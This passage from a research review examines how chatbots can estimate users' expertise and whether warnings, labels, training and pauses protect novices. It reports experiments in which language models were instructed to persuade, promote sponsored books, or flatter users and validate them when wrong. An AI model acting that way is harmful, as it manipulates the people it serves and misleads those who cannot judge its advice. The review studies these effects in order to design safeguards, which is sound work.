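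Two recent chatbot studies are consistent with this concern but don't settle it. In *ExPerT*, Park, Tark and Gong (2026) had students rate their expertise before each question they typed. Some raised their ratings during a session as the topic became familiar, and some lowered them when they met an unfamiliar concept. In the laptop study, self-rated novices who received fuller explanations reported learning more, but Schott and colleagues did not test whether they had. Neither study tested knowledge both before and after the conversation, so it is unclear how much of any rise in confidence was unjustified. An interface could ask for the rating before it displays its first answer, but the rating would then not reflect what the user learns later.

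### What the wording of a question reveals

Estimating knowledge from the user's own question avoids interrupting them. Kostric and colleagues summarize research on web search, which predates chatbots, showing that experts tend to write more structured and technical queries, use more precise vocabulary and reword their searches less. Novices tend to describe their situation in general terms and ask more clarifying questions. Schott and colleagues add, from consumer research, that novices tend to judge products by brand, price and reviews, which can make them easier to persuade.

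The kind of question a user asks also suggests how much they know. Park and colleagues gave their estimator explicit instructions for using this. A request for a definition usually lowers the estimate by one level, a question that links two concepts leaves it unchanged, and a question about constraints or special cases can raise it by one.

The conversations in *RecQuest* show that these signals can be faint. Experts, the people who scored in the top fifth on the test, mentioned 9.01 specific product features per conversation, such as disc brakes, while novices, the bottom fifth, mentioned 6.80. But the experts also wrote more, averaging 10.68 messages of 17.3 words to the novices' 9.87 messages of 14.0 words. Multiplying these averages gives about 185 words per expert and 138 per novice, so both groups mentioned roughly five features per hundred words. The experts may have mentioned more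 features mostly because they wrote more. Vocabulary also depended on the task. "Bird" was one of the words typical of novices in the camera conversations, probably because some of them repeated the task's story about photographing birds.

Three invented queries about annuities show how this kind of classifier can go wrong.

| Query | What a classifier would notice | Likely label | Who could have typed it |
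|---|---|---|---|
| "What is a fixed-term annuity?" | A request for a definition | Novice | A financial adviser who wants a simple wording for a client leaflet |
| "I have pension money. Is better annuity for some years or money stay in fund?" | A comparison in everyday words, with grammatical errors | Beginner | A former pension manager from Lisbon, writing in her second language |
| "How much does value protection reduce the guaranteed maturity amount on a ten-year term?" | Two technical terms and a question about a trade-off | Expert | Ines, who has copied both terms from a brochure |

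If the system underrated the adviser and the pension manager, they would see a warning or some evidence they didn't need. If it overrated Ines, she would lose her protection. Overrating her is easy because she can copy technical terms from brochures, websites and the chatbot's own answers. If the chatbot's first reply uses the phrase "guaranteed maturity amount", Ines is likely to use it in her next question, and a classifier that counts technical terms would then rate her as more knowledgeable only because she had read the reply.

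Follow-up questions give an estimator more evidence of what a user knows. In *RecQuest*, novices asked more clarifying questions, while experts refined their preferences more often. But these signals come only after the chatbot has started to answer. If its first reply to Ines includes the false claim that the income lasts for life, she will have read it before the interface can use these signals to estimate her knowledge.

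### Language models as estimators

A language model can weigh many of these features at once without anyone having to list them. It takes a question or a transcript, follows written instructions and assigns a level. *RecQuest* provides the most direct check of this approach, because Kostric and colleagues compared the estimates with tested knowledge. They counted the bottom fifth of test scores as novices, the top fifth as experts and everyone in between as intermediate, and tried three sets of instructions:

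- The holistic version gave the model the whole conversation and asked for one overall estimate.
- The evidence-based version told the model first to extract the technical phrases that the user had introduced, and then to base its estimate on those. This should help with terms that the user merely repeats from the chatbot, though not with terms from a brochure.
- The incremental version updated the estimate after each message. The level could rise or stay the same but never fall.

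The researchers ran each version on a small version of GPT-4.1 and on Llama 3.3, either with instructions alone or with three worked examples. The table shows the percentage of people each combination put at the right level.

| Version | GPT-4.1, no examples | GPT-4.1, examples | Llama 3.3, no examples | Llama 3.3, examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic | 30.5 | 37.8 | 35.4 | 49.0 |
| Evidence-based | 33.9 | 41.7 | 41.7 | 21.3 |
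| Incremental | 35.9 | 34.9 | 36.4 | 49.0 |

Picking one of the three levels at random would be right about 33% of the time. The researchers also trained two smaller models on 310 of the conversations and tested them on the other 205. The better one, ModernBERT, was right 52.4% of the time. But the study's definitions made about three-fifths of participants intermediate, so if the 205 conversations had the same mix, a program that called everyone intermediate would have been right about 60% of the time. ModernBERT also labelled too many people intermediate and missed many of the novices and experts, so it would be of little use to an interface that needs to find novices.

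Macro-F1 is a fairer measure here because it gives every level equal weight. It combines how many members of a level an estimator finds with how often it is right when it assigns that level. The best result was 0.382, from the evidence-based version on Llama 3.3 without examples, and most of its errors were between neighbouring levels. Random guessing would score about 0.31 on the same mix of people. The conversations therefore contain some information about knowledge, but these models extracted little of it. Kostric and colleagues describe the results as early evidence that the task is feasible, not as practical performance, and note that talkativeness, language proficiency and personality also affect how people write.

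To keep the incremental estimate stable, they never let it fall. That may suit a shopping assistant, but in a safeguard it works against novices. One phrase copied from a brochure would raise Ines's estimated level for the rest of the conversation, even if her next message showed that she hadn't understood it. Letting signs of confusion lower the estimate would suit her better.

#### 25,033 Copilot conversations

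*Speaking the Right Language* (Palta, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar method to 25,033 real conversations, mostly in English, with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from June 2024. GPT-4-Turbo received only the user's side of each conversation and definitions of five levels of expertise. It labelled 63.9% of users as novices, 12.6% as beginners, 16.7% as intermediate, 5.2% as proficient and 1.6% as experts.

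Nobody tested what these chatbot users knew, so the classifier's labels don't establish that nearly two-thirds of them are novices. Its definition of a novice included people who ask vague or general questions, so it probably treats a lack of evidence as a lack of knowledge. For example, someone who asks for a birthday poem may know a lot about poetry without showing it, and creative writing and editing made up 27% of the conversations. For a safeguard, underestimating knowledge is safer than overestimating it, but an interface that treated most users as novices would adapt very little to what each user knows.

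As a check, three of the researchers each labelled 50 conversations. They used three levels because they found five very hard to tell apart, and their labels matched a three-level classifier's at least 70% of the time. But if the two lowest of the five levels correspond to "beginner" on the three-level scale, 76.5% of all the users in the study were beginners, so labelling every conversation "beginner" would probably have matched the classifier about as often.

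Palta and colleagues also had GPT-4-Turbo infer each user's level from Copilot's replies alone, and compared this estimate with the one from the user's own words. By this comparison, Copilot answered above the user's apparent level in 57.4% of conversations and below it in only 4.2%. A model-generated satisfaction score was higher when Copilot answered at a proficient or expert level, whatever the user's level, and lower when Copilot answered below the user's level. A developer who tuned a chatbot for satisfaction would therefore have little reason to correct its overestimates of novices.

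#### Typing behaviour

Park and colleagues added how people type as an input. Forty university students used a chatbot to investigate one topic in each of three fields: chemistry, computer science and business. They asked 1,270 questions in total and rated their expertise from novice to expert before each one. The interface recorded every key press, and the system calculated twelve numbers for each word, including how long the student held down the keys, how regular the gaps between keys were and how often they pressed backspace. Students with higher self-ratings typed technical terms faster and more evenly.

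GPT-4.1 then received the question, the typing data and ten other questions from the same student with their self-ratings. Park and colleagues instructed it to take a baseline from those ten questions and adjust it for the current one, normally by no more than one level. The model could lower its estimate if the student hesitated over technical terms, but could not raise it because the student typed fluently. Technical terms on their own counted as weak evidence, since a novice might have copied them from class notes. The researchers included these rules to avoid overestimating expertise, which is also the right priority for a system that protects novices.

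On the five-level scale, the full version's estimates differed from the students' self-ratings by 0.398 levels on average. The error was 0.488 with only the text of the questions and 0.790 with only the typing data. Two of the questions show how combining the inputs can correct errors. One student, a self-rated expert, asked the chatbot to tell them everything about two methods of scheduling computer processes. The text-only version classified this as a novice's request for an overview, but the full version labelled the student an expert. Another student, a self-rated beginner, fluently typed a question about spectroscopy. The typing-only version labelled them proficient, but the full version matched their self-rating.

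Park and colleagues report that *ExPerT*'s error was 65.7% lower than that of the best earlier method, which had an error of 1.162 levels. A classifier based on the Copilot study did worse, with an error of 1.307. But the earlier methods are a weak basis for comparison. Students rated themselves novices on 651 of the 1,270 questions, so always answering "novice" would have given an error of about 0.95, lower than any of those methods. *ExPerT* does much better than that, but much of its advantage probably comes from the ten self-ratings it starts with. Its estimates were less accurate when these came from other students. A first-time chatbot user has no such history. For a regular user, repeating their usual self-rating for the topic might work nearly as well as *ExPerT*, but the main comparison doesn't test this.

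Relying on a person's history also creates a problem for people like Ines, because the baseline can draw on other subjects. In one published example, the model cited a student's work in finance to support its estimate for a chemistry question. If Ines's earlier questions about payroll tax had set her baseline at expert, her first question about annuities would normally lower her estimated level only to proficient.

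The accuracy figures also measure how well the system predicts users' self-ratings, which can differ from what they know. The two were related in this group. Students who rated themselves proficient or expert on a task averaged more than 7 out of 9 on a final quiz, compared with 5.1 to 5.8 for self-rated novices, although the quiz also reflected what they had learned during the session. But these students had coursework and grades to judge themselves by, some of them in the subjects the tasks covered, and other users may not. A system that predicted self-ratings perfectly would still classify a user as an expert if she wrongly believed she was one.

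The laboratory setting also helped, because students typed on computers that the researchers provided, with copying and pasting disabled. Elsewhere, people paste text, dictate or type with their thumbs, and typing speed varies with tiredness, unfamiliar keyboards and motor impairments as well as knowledge. Recording keystrokes also raises privacy concerns.

#### Years of workplace messages

A longer record might help when one conversation contains too little information. Watanabe and Ishimaru (2026), in *Can AI Guess What You Know?*, tested this with seven and a half years of one organisation's messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. Seven language models picked out names of technologies, methods and concepts, and marked each as known, maybe known or unknown to a given person. The researchers averaged these marks across chat channels. Then 27 people rated their own knowledge of the terms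 from 0 to 100 without seeing the estimates.

The average error ranged from 21.1 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 33.4 for GPT-4o. If the self-ratings were spread evenly from 0 to 100, answering 50 every time would give an average error of 25 points, and only the two Gemini models did better. The real ratings were probably less even, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests most of the models were of little use for judging what an individual knew about a particular term.

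More text did not help much either. Participants had sent between 3 and 10,819 messages, and errors were relatively large for those with very few. Beyond that minimum, errors did not fall systematically as the number of messages grew. Watanabe and Ishimaru suggest that much workplace chat consists of acknowledgements, small talk and coordination, which provide little information about expertise. A chatbot that stores a user's past conversations would have the same problem if most of them were requests for recipes and rewritten emails.

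The models in all of these experiments are at least a year old, and current ones may well be better estimators. In the workplace results, though, GPT-5 had an error of 32.7 points, less than one point better than GPT-4o, which OpenAI released more than a year earlier. Newer models also can't recover information that users never put into their messages.

### How users react to answers at their level

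A good estimate is useful only if people accept how the interface uses it. In a follow-up to the typing study, 16 of the students rated new answers to 522 of their earlier questions. Answers that ignored their expertise scored 3.59 out of 5 for satisfaction, compared with 3.98 for answers written for the level the system had predicted and 4.01 for the level they had reported. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant. Users may therefore be satisfied with somewhat inaccurate estimates, but their satisfaction doesn't show that they could judge the answers any better.

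Schott and colleagues studied in more detail how to present advice, using a scripted laptop adviser called Cleo. Participants rated their own knowledge, but Cleo did not adapt to them. Instead, the researchers randomly assigned both novices and experts to one of four formats. The plainest gave only a recommended specification, such as 8 to 16 GB of memory. Another added a category, such as "mid-range". A third instead added a sentence on what memory does, and the fullest included both. Participants then rated, from 1 to 5, whether they had received the right amount of information and whether they could trust the chatbot.

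| Format | Right amount, novices | Right amount, experts | Trust, novices | Trust, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification only | 3.10 | 3.26 | 3.38 | 3.29 |
| With category | 2.67 | 3.25 | 2.83 | 3.18 |
| With explanation | 3.31 | 3.69 | 3.46 | 3.69 |
| With both | 3.91 | 3.96 | 3.80 | 3.76 |

Novices found the amount of information in the fullest format significantly more appropriate than in the plain format or the one with categories alone. When asked what else would have helped, 60% of novices who had received no explanations mentioned confusion about technical terms, compared with 34% of those who had received the fullest format. Among experts, no differences between formats were significant. Schott and colleagues had expected experts to prefer the bare specification but found no sign of this, and they recommend showing everyone the fullest format.

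The study had only 30 to 35 experts per format and could have missed mild irritation among them, but their average ratings rose with explanations. If this holds more widely, an interface can explain its terms to everyone without estimating what anyone knows. But a compulsory pause is far more intrusive than a sentence about memory, and experts may be less patient with it.

For novices, the fullest format also increased trust compared with categories alone. This was harmless because the study didn't test bad advice. If Cleo had recommended the wrong laptop, the same clear explanations might have made that advice easier to believe.

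The most useful result for designing a safeguard may come from a side question that asked whether Cleo's recommendations were accurate. Of the 125 self-rated novices, 53 answered "I don't know", compared with 13 of the 126 self-rated experts. Many novices evidently realised that they could not judge the advice. An interface could similarly ask Ines, "Can you tell whether this answer is right?", which is a narrower question than how much she knows about annuities. It would still miss users who are confident in a wrong judgement.

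## Warnings and training given before a conversation, and labels on AI content

When an interface estimates that Ines may not be able to judge an answer about annuities, the simplest thing it can do is warn her before the conversation that chatbots can be biased, put a label on the screen, or offer a short lesson in how language models work. Researchers have tested all three in randomised experiments. The results measure how an intervention affects the people who see it, but not how well an interface can choose when to intervene based on what a user knows, because participants were assigned at random regardless of their knowledge. A few sentences reduced persuasion considerably in some experiments and made almost no difference in others.

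### Why a warning might work or fail

In 1994, Marian Friestad and Peter Wright set out persuasion knowledge theory, which holds that people learn over their lives how others try to influence them. When people recognise an attempt, they interpret the same words differently, as when they realise that the person complimenting them is selling a car. The theory separates this persuasion knowledge from what people know about the persuader and about the topic. A warning can add to people's knowledge of persuasion and of the persuader, but not to their knowledge of the topic.

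In a 1977 study of forewarning, Petty and Cacioppo proposed a more specific mechanism, in which people who expect a persuasive message think up objections that then help them resist it. In 2003, Wendy Wood and Jeffrey Quinn combined the research on forewarning in two meta-analyses and found that recognising an intention to persuade generally creates resistance.

This mechanism is a problem for an interface meant to protect novices, because people need to know something about a subject to raise objections. Warnings might therefore help experts most, even though novices need them more. If Ines learns that a chatbot may be pushing annuities, she can trust all of its claims a little less, but she still can't tell that the one about lifetime income is false. A retired actuary given the same warning would know which claims to check.

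A warning can also fail with people who believe it. Learning that an adviser earns a commission doesn't erase the reasons the adviser gave, some of which may be good. Chan and Sengupta found in 2010, for example, that flattery continued to influence people who recognised it as insincere.

### A warning about motives

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, a September 2026 preprint by Reed Orchinik and David Rand, reports the most encouraging results. Their general warning, just under 60 words long, told people that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, and that besides making mistakes they can have "motives beyond just providing accurate information". It also told them that someone can prompt the models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may emphasise one side of an issue.

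In the first study, 1,992 Americans answered questions about housing and zoning, then had at least three exchanges with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. The model argued against each person's initial position, or in a randomly chosen direction if they started between 40 and 60 on the 100-point scale. The outcome measure averaged four attitude ratings and a choice between two organisations to receive a $100 donation. People who had seen the warning ended up 1.81 points further from the AI's position (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 2.89).

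In the second study, 1,216 participants each discussed one of 15 political issues, such as the minimum wage or the death penalty, with Grok 4.5. The general warning reduced attitude change by 3.23 points, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053). A specific warning, which also disclosed the side the model was instructed to argue for, reduced it by 3.50 points (p = 0.046). The difference between the two warnings was negligible, perhaps because participants could tell which side the model was arguing for as soon as it started, and so learned little from the disclosure.

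Pooling both studies, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings reduced attitude change by 48.1% (36.8% to 59.5%), or by 2.06 points on the 100-point scale (0.73 to 3.40). People without a warning moved by a pooled average of 8.42 points (0.50 to 16.34). The 2.06-point reduction is only about a quarter of that average, though the wide interval makes this fraction rough. The two percentages can differ because averaging the percentage reductions across issues is not the same as dividing the average reduction by the average change. If a warning takes 2 points off a 4-point change on one issue and 2 points off a 16-point change on another, the average reduction is 31%, but the total change falls by only 20%. The 48.1% figure therefore describes the typical percentage reduction across issues and conditions better than it describes the total amount of persuasion that the warnings prevented.

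Another complication is that the raw figures may understate the share of real persuasion that the warning prevented. People who give an extreme rating often give a milder one the next time, even if nobody has argued with them. Because the AI pushed most participants away from the end of the scale where they started, some of this drift looks like persuasion. It cancels out in the comparison between people with and without a warning, but it inflates the persuasion total used to calculate the percentage.

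The warning's effect did not vary significantly across issues or studies, but the second study had only about 27 people for each combination of issue and condition, so the test would have missed most real differences. More people dropped out after being assigned to the specific warning (11.6%, against 7.9% without a warning), but the pooled reduction was still 45.9% without that group.

Overall trust in generative AI was 0.83 points lower with a warning, but the difference was not significant (interval −2.35 to 0.69). Orchinik and Rand take this as a sign that the warning protects against political persuasion without making people suspicious of AI in general. The result does not show that warned people were better at telling accurate arguments from inaccurate ones, because the studies did not compare reactions to the two. Orchinik and Rand leave that comparison, and the effect of warnings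 on beneficial persuasion, to future work. They also note that the issues they used were contested, with reasonable arguments on both sides, and that warnings may work differently when factual beliefs are at stake.

### Warnings that the chatbot favours the other party

In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) studied 2,144 Americans. Each held at least one of six misconceptions about economic questions on which academic economists largely agree, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. GPT-4.1 had three rounds to talk each participant out of one misconception, with instructions to be persuasive but truthful.

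One group received no message before the conversation. Another read that AI systems are helpful tools rather than final authorities and can show bias despite their designers' efforts. Two other groups read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the political party they opposed. One of these groups saw a stronger version of the warning, which added facts about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, such as his political donations, and a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

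Belief in the misconception, measured on a scale from 0 to 4, fell by 1.20 points among people who saw no message, 0.93 points among those who saw the milder partisan warning and 0.86 points among those who saw the stronger one. The partisan warnings therefore reduced persuasion by 23% and 28%, and the effects of both differed significantly from that of the message about bias in general. Among people who had strongly believed the misconception, 34.4% of those who saw no message abandoned it completely, compared with 22.1% of those who saw the stronger warning.

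The warnings therefore helped people keep views that economists consider wrong. They reduced acceptance of accurate claims, and because the chatbot made no deliberately false claims, the experiment can't show whether acceptance of those would have fallen further. The stronger warning also slightly reduced general trust in AI (by 0.10 standard deviations) and willingness to let AI challenge one's opinions again (by 0.20). These side effects could make people less likely to consult a chatbot that would have corrected them.

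To find out how the warnings worked, DiGiuseppe and Robison had a language model compare 2,010 transcripts in pairs and judge which participant had argued more. Each transcript went through about 60 comparisons, and a statistical model converted the results into a score for how much each participant argued. People who received the stronger warning wrote more and argued more. There was little sign that they disengaged or dismissed the chatbot's points. This is close to what forewarning research would predict, except that their objections defended a misconception.

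### Writing suggestions, sponsored books and flattery

Other forms of AI influence have proved harder to reduce with a warning. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (*Science Advances*, March 2026), Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues asked 2,582 people to write about public issues. An AI assistant suggested ways to complete their sentences that favoured one side. The topics included the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions and, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, standardised testing in education. In a survey afterwards, participants' attitudes had moved towards the assistant's position.

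The researchers told some participants about the bias before they wrote and others afterwards. According to UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known*, neither message reduced the shift in opinion. The suggestions also influenced people more than similar content did as static text, so writing with them adds to their influence. One plausible reason is that people who accept a suggested phrase put its argument into their own essay, where it no longer looks like someone else's attempt to persuade them, so they may not see that a warning about persuasion applies to it.

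Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 frequent readers of e-books to choose one to receive after the experiment. They had secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. Among people who used a conventional search page with sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose a sponsored one, hardly more than chance. When a chatbot was instructed to promote those books, 61.2% did. Another group used the same kind of chatbot but was warned beforehand that it would promote some products, and saw a "Sponsored" label beside each of those products. In this group, 55.5% still chose a sponsored book, and the 5.7-point difference between the two chatbot groups was not statistically significant.

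The warning and labels did help people notice the promotion. A measure of how accurately they identified promoted books rose from 17.9% to 35.1%, which is still low for a group with labels on the screen. After choosing a book, participants could swap it for a dollar, and they could reconsider once the researchers had revealed which books were sponsored. The share who kept their book then fell by about 5 percentage points, and the drop was nearly the same in the group that had seen the warning and labels. Either many people had not taken in the labels, or the full explanation bothered them in a way that a label did not.

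Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested warnings about sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user. In their experiment, 2,610 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their behaviour as reasonable and justified. A banner stayed above the chat for all eight turns. One version warned that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". A longer version added that this has been shown to harm relationships and well-being.

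Both warnings made the chatbot seem less objective, by 0.11 standard deviations, and reduced trust in its moral qualities by 0.18 and 0.16. Participants' belief that they had been in the right fell by 0.08 and 0.09, neither significantly. Their willingness to apologise or make amends hardly changed, rising by 0.06 with the shorter warning and falling by 0.01 with the longer one. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that the warnings changed what people thought of the AI without reliably reducing its influence on them.

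The evidence supports that conclusion fairly well for willingness to make amends. It is much weaker for the belief in being right, because a significant reduction of 0.11 and a non-significant one of 0.09 are almost the same size. Before collecting data, the researchers also decided to accept "no meaningful effect" only if the confidence interval ruled out an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations. The intervals for belief in being right extend to improvements of 0.19 and 0.20, so this part of the result is inconclusive by the study's own rule.

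Ibrahim and colleagues suggest several reasons why the warnings did so little. Participants felt just as understood and cared for as they did without a warning, and this feeling may be what influences them. People also tend to think that a bias affects others more than themselves. Finally, a warning may give users the impression that they now understand the system, which could make them more willing to rely on it.

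### Labels that identify content as AI-generated

A label that identifies the author as an AI gives no information about the author's motives or accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues tested a banner that read "This chatbot is AI, not human" and did not detect an effect on any measure. Participants had just started chatting with a chatbot, so they probably already knew this. The researchers note that recent legislative proposals on the social use of AI focus on this kind of disclosure, and cite bills in California and New York.

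Labels could matter more on a leaflet or a social media post, where readers may assume that a person wrote the text, but even there the findings are not promising. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) cites 2025 work by Gallegos and colleagues for the conclusion that labelling messages as AI-generated does not reliably make them less persuasive. Boissin and colleagues found that conversations with a language model reduced conspiracy beliefs even when people thought it was human.

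Persuasion knowledge theory can account for this. Readers who learn that an AI wrote an argument have no particular reason to suspect an ulterior motive. If they regard machines as neutral, the label might even reassure them. For Ines, "written by AI" would be much less useful than "the company that sells this annuity pays for this chatbot", and neither label would correct the claim about lifetime income.

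### Training people by having them play the model

Fan and colleagues gave people a lesson instead of a warning. In the lesson, called LLMimic, players spend about 15 minutes acting as a language model in training. They first predict the next word in a sentence, then answer questions by imitating examples, and finally choose which of two acceptable answers a scoring system rates higher. A wrong choice raises their error score. The lesson also covers stereotypes and manipulative text, and players produce persuasive messages about losing weight.

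Of the 274 Americans in the experiment, 141 completed the lesson and 133 watched a video on the history of AI. Each then talked to one of three chatbots built on GPT-4o. One asked for a donation to Save the Children, one tried to get money without offering any cause, and one helped to book a hotel while favouring certain "Featured" hotels. The lesson reduced the odds of persuasion by 42% across the three scenarios. In the control group, 32.4% of people paid the chatbot that offered no cause, and a 42% reduction in the odds would lower that to about 22%. The interval is wide, from a 4% to a 65% reduction in the odds.

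The lesson lowered the proportion who went along with the chatbot in all three scenarios, including the charity one, which suggests general resistance. Fan and colleagues acknowledge this but also see signs of discernment. Among people who paid anything, those who had taken the lesson gave more to charity ($71.81 against $62.54) and less to the chatbot without a cause ($43.18 against $60.82). These averages exclude everyone who refused, and because the lesson affected who refused, the two groups may contain different kinds of people.

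Fan and colleagues class hotel booking as an ethical scenario, and they also find it encouraging that people who had taken the lesson rated the hotel chatbot as more truthful (6.17 out of 7, against 5.31). But in their own analysis of the transcripts, this chatbot used biased information in 23.2% of its sentences, far more often than the chatbot that solicited money, so the higher rating is weak evidence that the lesson taught people to tell good advice from bad.

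It is also unclear which part of the lesson worked. Self-rated AI literacy rose by almost 4 points on a scale from 10 to 70, but people with higher AI literacy were no harder to persuade. Yazan and colleagues also found no protective effect of self-rated AI literacy in their flood-barrier experiment. Trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups, so it can't explain the difference either. The examples of manipulation may have mattered more than the lesson on how models learn, in which case LLMimic works partly as a long warning. Puppart and Aru (2025, cited by Ibrahim and colleagues) found that a short AI literacy lesson did not reduce overreliance on incorrect recommendations from ChatGPT. Such overreliance is closer to Ines's problem, which is one false statement among several true ones.

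### Why the results conflict

The warning experiments differ in so many ways at once that a comparison can rule out some explanations but can't establish one.

| Study | What the message told people | How the AI influenced them | Effect of the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchinik and Rand | AI can have motives and be one-sided | Argued against most people's views | 2.06 points less attitude change, out of 100 |
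| DiGiuseppe and Robison | ChatGPT leans towards the other party | Argued against a misconception | 23% to 28% less belief change |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | The writing assistant is biased | Completed their sentences | No reduction |
| Salvi and colleagues | The chatbot will promote some products, which carry labels | Recommended books | 5.7 points fewer sponsored choices, not significant |
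| Ibrahim and colleagues | The chatbot may agree even when people are wrong | Took their side | No reliable reduction |

Warnings can fail even when the topic is political. The writing assistant also dealt with political issues, and a 2026 paper on sycophancy by Marvel and Ju found that warnings did not stop agreeable chatbots from making people overconfident in political discussions.

How clearly a warning states the intent to persuade doesn't explain the pattern either. Salvi and colleagues told shoppers that the chatbot would promote certain products, and it kept most of its influence. DiGiuseppe and Robison warned people only that ChatGPT might "inadvertently" reflect the other side's views, yet this milder message cut persuasion by 23%.

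Inattention probably explains some of the shopping result, since so few people identified the promoted books. In the economics experiment, by contrast, between 76% and 80% of participants could later say correctly whether they had read about a bias and which one. But inattention can't be the full explanation. The sycophancy banners changed people's opinion of the chatbot, so at least some of them had read the text.

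Sample size explains part of the conflict between these results. In the shopping experiment, the published standard errors imply that the warning's true effect was between a reduction of about 12.5 percentage points and an increase of about 1. If 20% of people would have picked a sponsored book by chance, the chatbot raised that share by about 41 points. The data therefore rule out the possibility that the warning halved persuasion, but not that it reduced persuasion by a quarter, as the partisan warnings did.

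The sycophancy experiment is compatible with a modest effect for a similar reason. If attitudes in the political studies had a standard deviation of 25 to 30 points, which is common on such scales, the pooled reduction of 2.06 points would be about 0.07 to 0.08 standard deviations. That is slightly less than the non-significant reductions in people's belief that they were right in the sycophancy experiment. Orchinik and Rand could detect such a small effect because they had measured attitudes before the conversation and could adjust for them, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues measured their outcomes only afterwards. The sycophancy experiment also didn't include a chatbot that didn't flatter, so it can't show what share of the flattery's influence the warnings removed. The difference between "half of the persuasion" and "no reliable effect" may partly come from expressing effects of the same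 size on different scales.

The outcomes also differ in how easily they change. A little extra doubt is enough to lower an attitude rating by two points, but it changes which book someone chooses only if another book was nearly as attractive. Shoppers also had little reason to resist the promotion. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were on average as good as the others, and someone who knew about the promotion could sensibly choose one anyway. People would have a better reason to change their minds about a misleading recommendation for a pension product.

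Another possible explanation, which fits most of the results, is that warnings work mainly when the AI argues against a view people already hold. It did so for nearly everyone in the two sets of experiments with clear reductions. In the sycophancy experiment, the AI agreed with participants, so heeding the warning meant questioning their own view. The shoppers had not yet chosen a book, so they had no choice to defend. The writing experiments fit less well, because a fixed bias must have gone against some participants' views, although a suggested phrase is less obviously an opposing argument than a chatbot's reply. Researchers could test this explanation by giving the same warning to people whose chatbot agrees with them, people whose chatbot disagrees, and people who have no opinion.

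### Whether topic knowledge changes the effect

DiGiuseppe and Robison are the only researchers here who report whether a warning's effect depended on topic knowledge. Before the conversation, participants rated how much they knew about each economic topic, from "not at all" to "a great deal". The warning's effect did not detectably vary with these ratings, which is weak evidence against the worry that warnings help only people who already know a lot.

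This is weak evidence, however. Participants rated their own knowledge, and everyone in the analysis believed a misconception about the topic they discussed, so those who claimed to know a great deal were at least partly misinformed. Their objections could have come from conviction as easily as from knowledge. The experiment was also too small to reliably compare Democrats with Republicans, or people with different levels of self-rated knowledge.

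Ines knows nothing about annuities and has no view to defend. She is more like the book shoppers, who mostly took what the chatbot promoted, than like someone arguing about the minimum wage. A warning that made her doubt everything the chatbot said might keep her from making a bad purchase, but she would still need another way to learn that the income stops.

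## Alerts, pauses and confirmation steps during a conversation

While a warning before a conversation has to cover everything the chatbot might say, an interruption can come just as Ines reads that an annuity's income lasts for life, and it can require her to do something before she goes on. The experiments below mostly test the intervention, which is the third step of the four-step design. One also tested a trigger, but it responded to manipulative replies from the chatbot, not to an estimate of what the user knew.

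### Six forms of interruption

| Form | What Ines has to do | Thought it is meant to provoke |
|---|---|---|
| Passing alert | Nothing; she can dismiss it and read on | Is something wrong with this reply? |
| Delay | Wait, perhaps 30 seconds, for the answer to appear | What do I expect the answer to be? |
| Reflective question | Read a question, such as what happens to the income when the term ends | Do I know this, or am I assuming it? |
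| Own answer first | Say whether she would buy the annuity before she sees the recommendation | Why does the chatbot disagree with me? |
| Required reason | Type why she accepts the answer before the quotation button works | Can I justify this without repeating the chatbot? |
| Click to reveal | Click past a notice to read hidden text | Do I want to read this, given what the notice says about it? |

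The table runs from the least to the most restrictive form, which is not quite the order of effort. Clicking takes less work than writing a reason, but anyone who doesn't click never reads the hidden text. The forms also require different amounts of knowledge. Ines can wait 30 seconds without knowing anything about annuities, but she would be guessing if she had to give her own answer first.

### Where cognitive forcing came from

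Medicine used pauses and confirmation steps first. Checklists and diagnostic time-outs, which researchers call cognitive forcing functions, make doctors reconsider a diagnosis that came to them quickly. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They suspected that people seldom work through an AI's explanation and instead see the AI as competent because it gave one.

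Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals. For each meal, they picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and then a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour, choosing from about ten options each time. A simulated AI suggested answers. It identified the right ingredient to remove in 75% of the meals and overlooked it in the rest. Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, in some cases with a note on how confident the AI was. Others used one of three forcing designs:

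- The suggestion appeared only if they clicked a button to ask for it.
- They answered first, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
- They waited 30 seconds, supposedly while the AI processed the image.

The table shows the average percentage of decisions in each category.

| Outcome | No AI | Explanation shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: accepted its choice of ingredient to remove | – | 64 | 48 |
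| AI wrong: removed the right ingredient | 49 | 8 | 27 |
| AI wrong: both choices right | 18 | 3 | 9 |
| All meals: removed the right ingredient | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| All meals: both choices right | 17 | 35 | 33 |

Forcing reduced overreliance when people chose which ingredient to remove, with no significant difference between the three designs. For the complete decision, which included the replacement, overreliance fell only slightly, from 30% to 26%, and the change was not significant. On the meals that the AI got wrong, people still did much better without it.

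Across all meals, forcing did not significantly change the number of correct decisions, because it also made people reject some good suggestions. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people removed the right ingredient about 72% of the time with an immediate explanation and 67% with forcing. Discernment, the gap between how often people followed good and bad advice, therefore rose from about 8 points (72 minus 64) to about 19 (67 minus 48). People judged the advice better, but because the AI was right three times out of four, the losses on good advice roughly cancelled the gains on bad advice.

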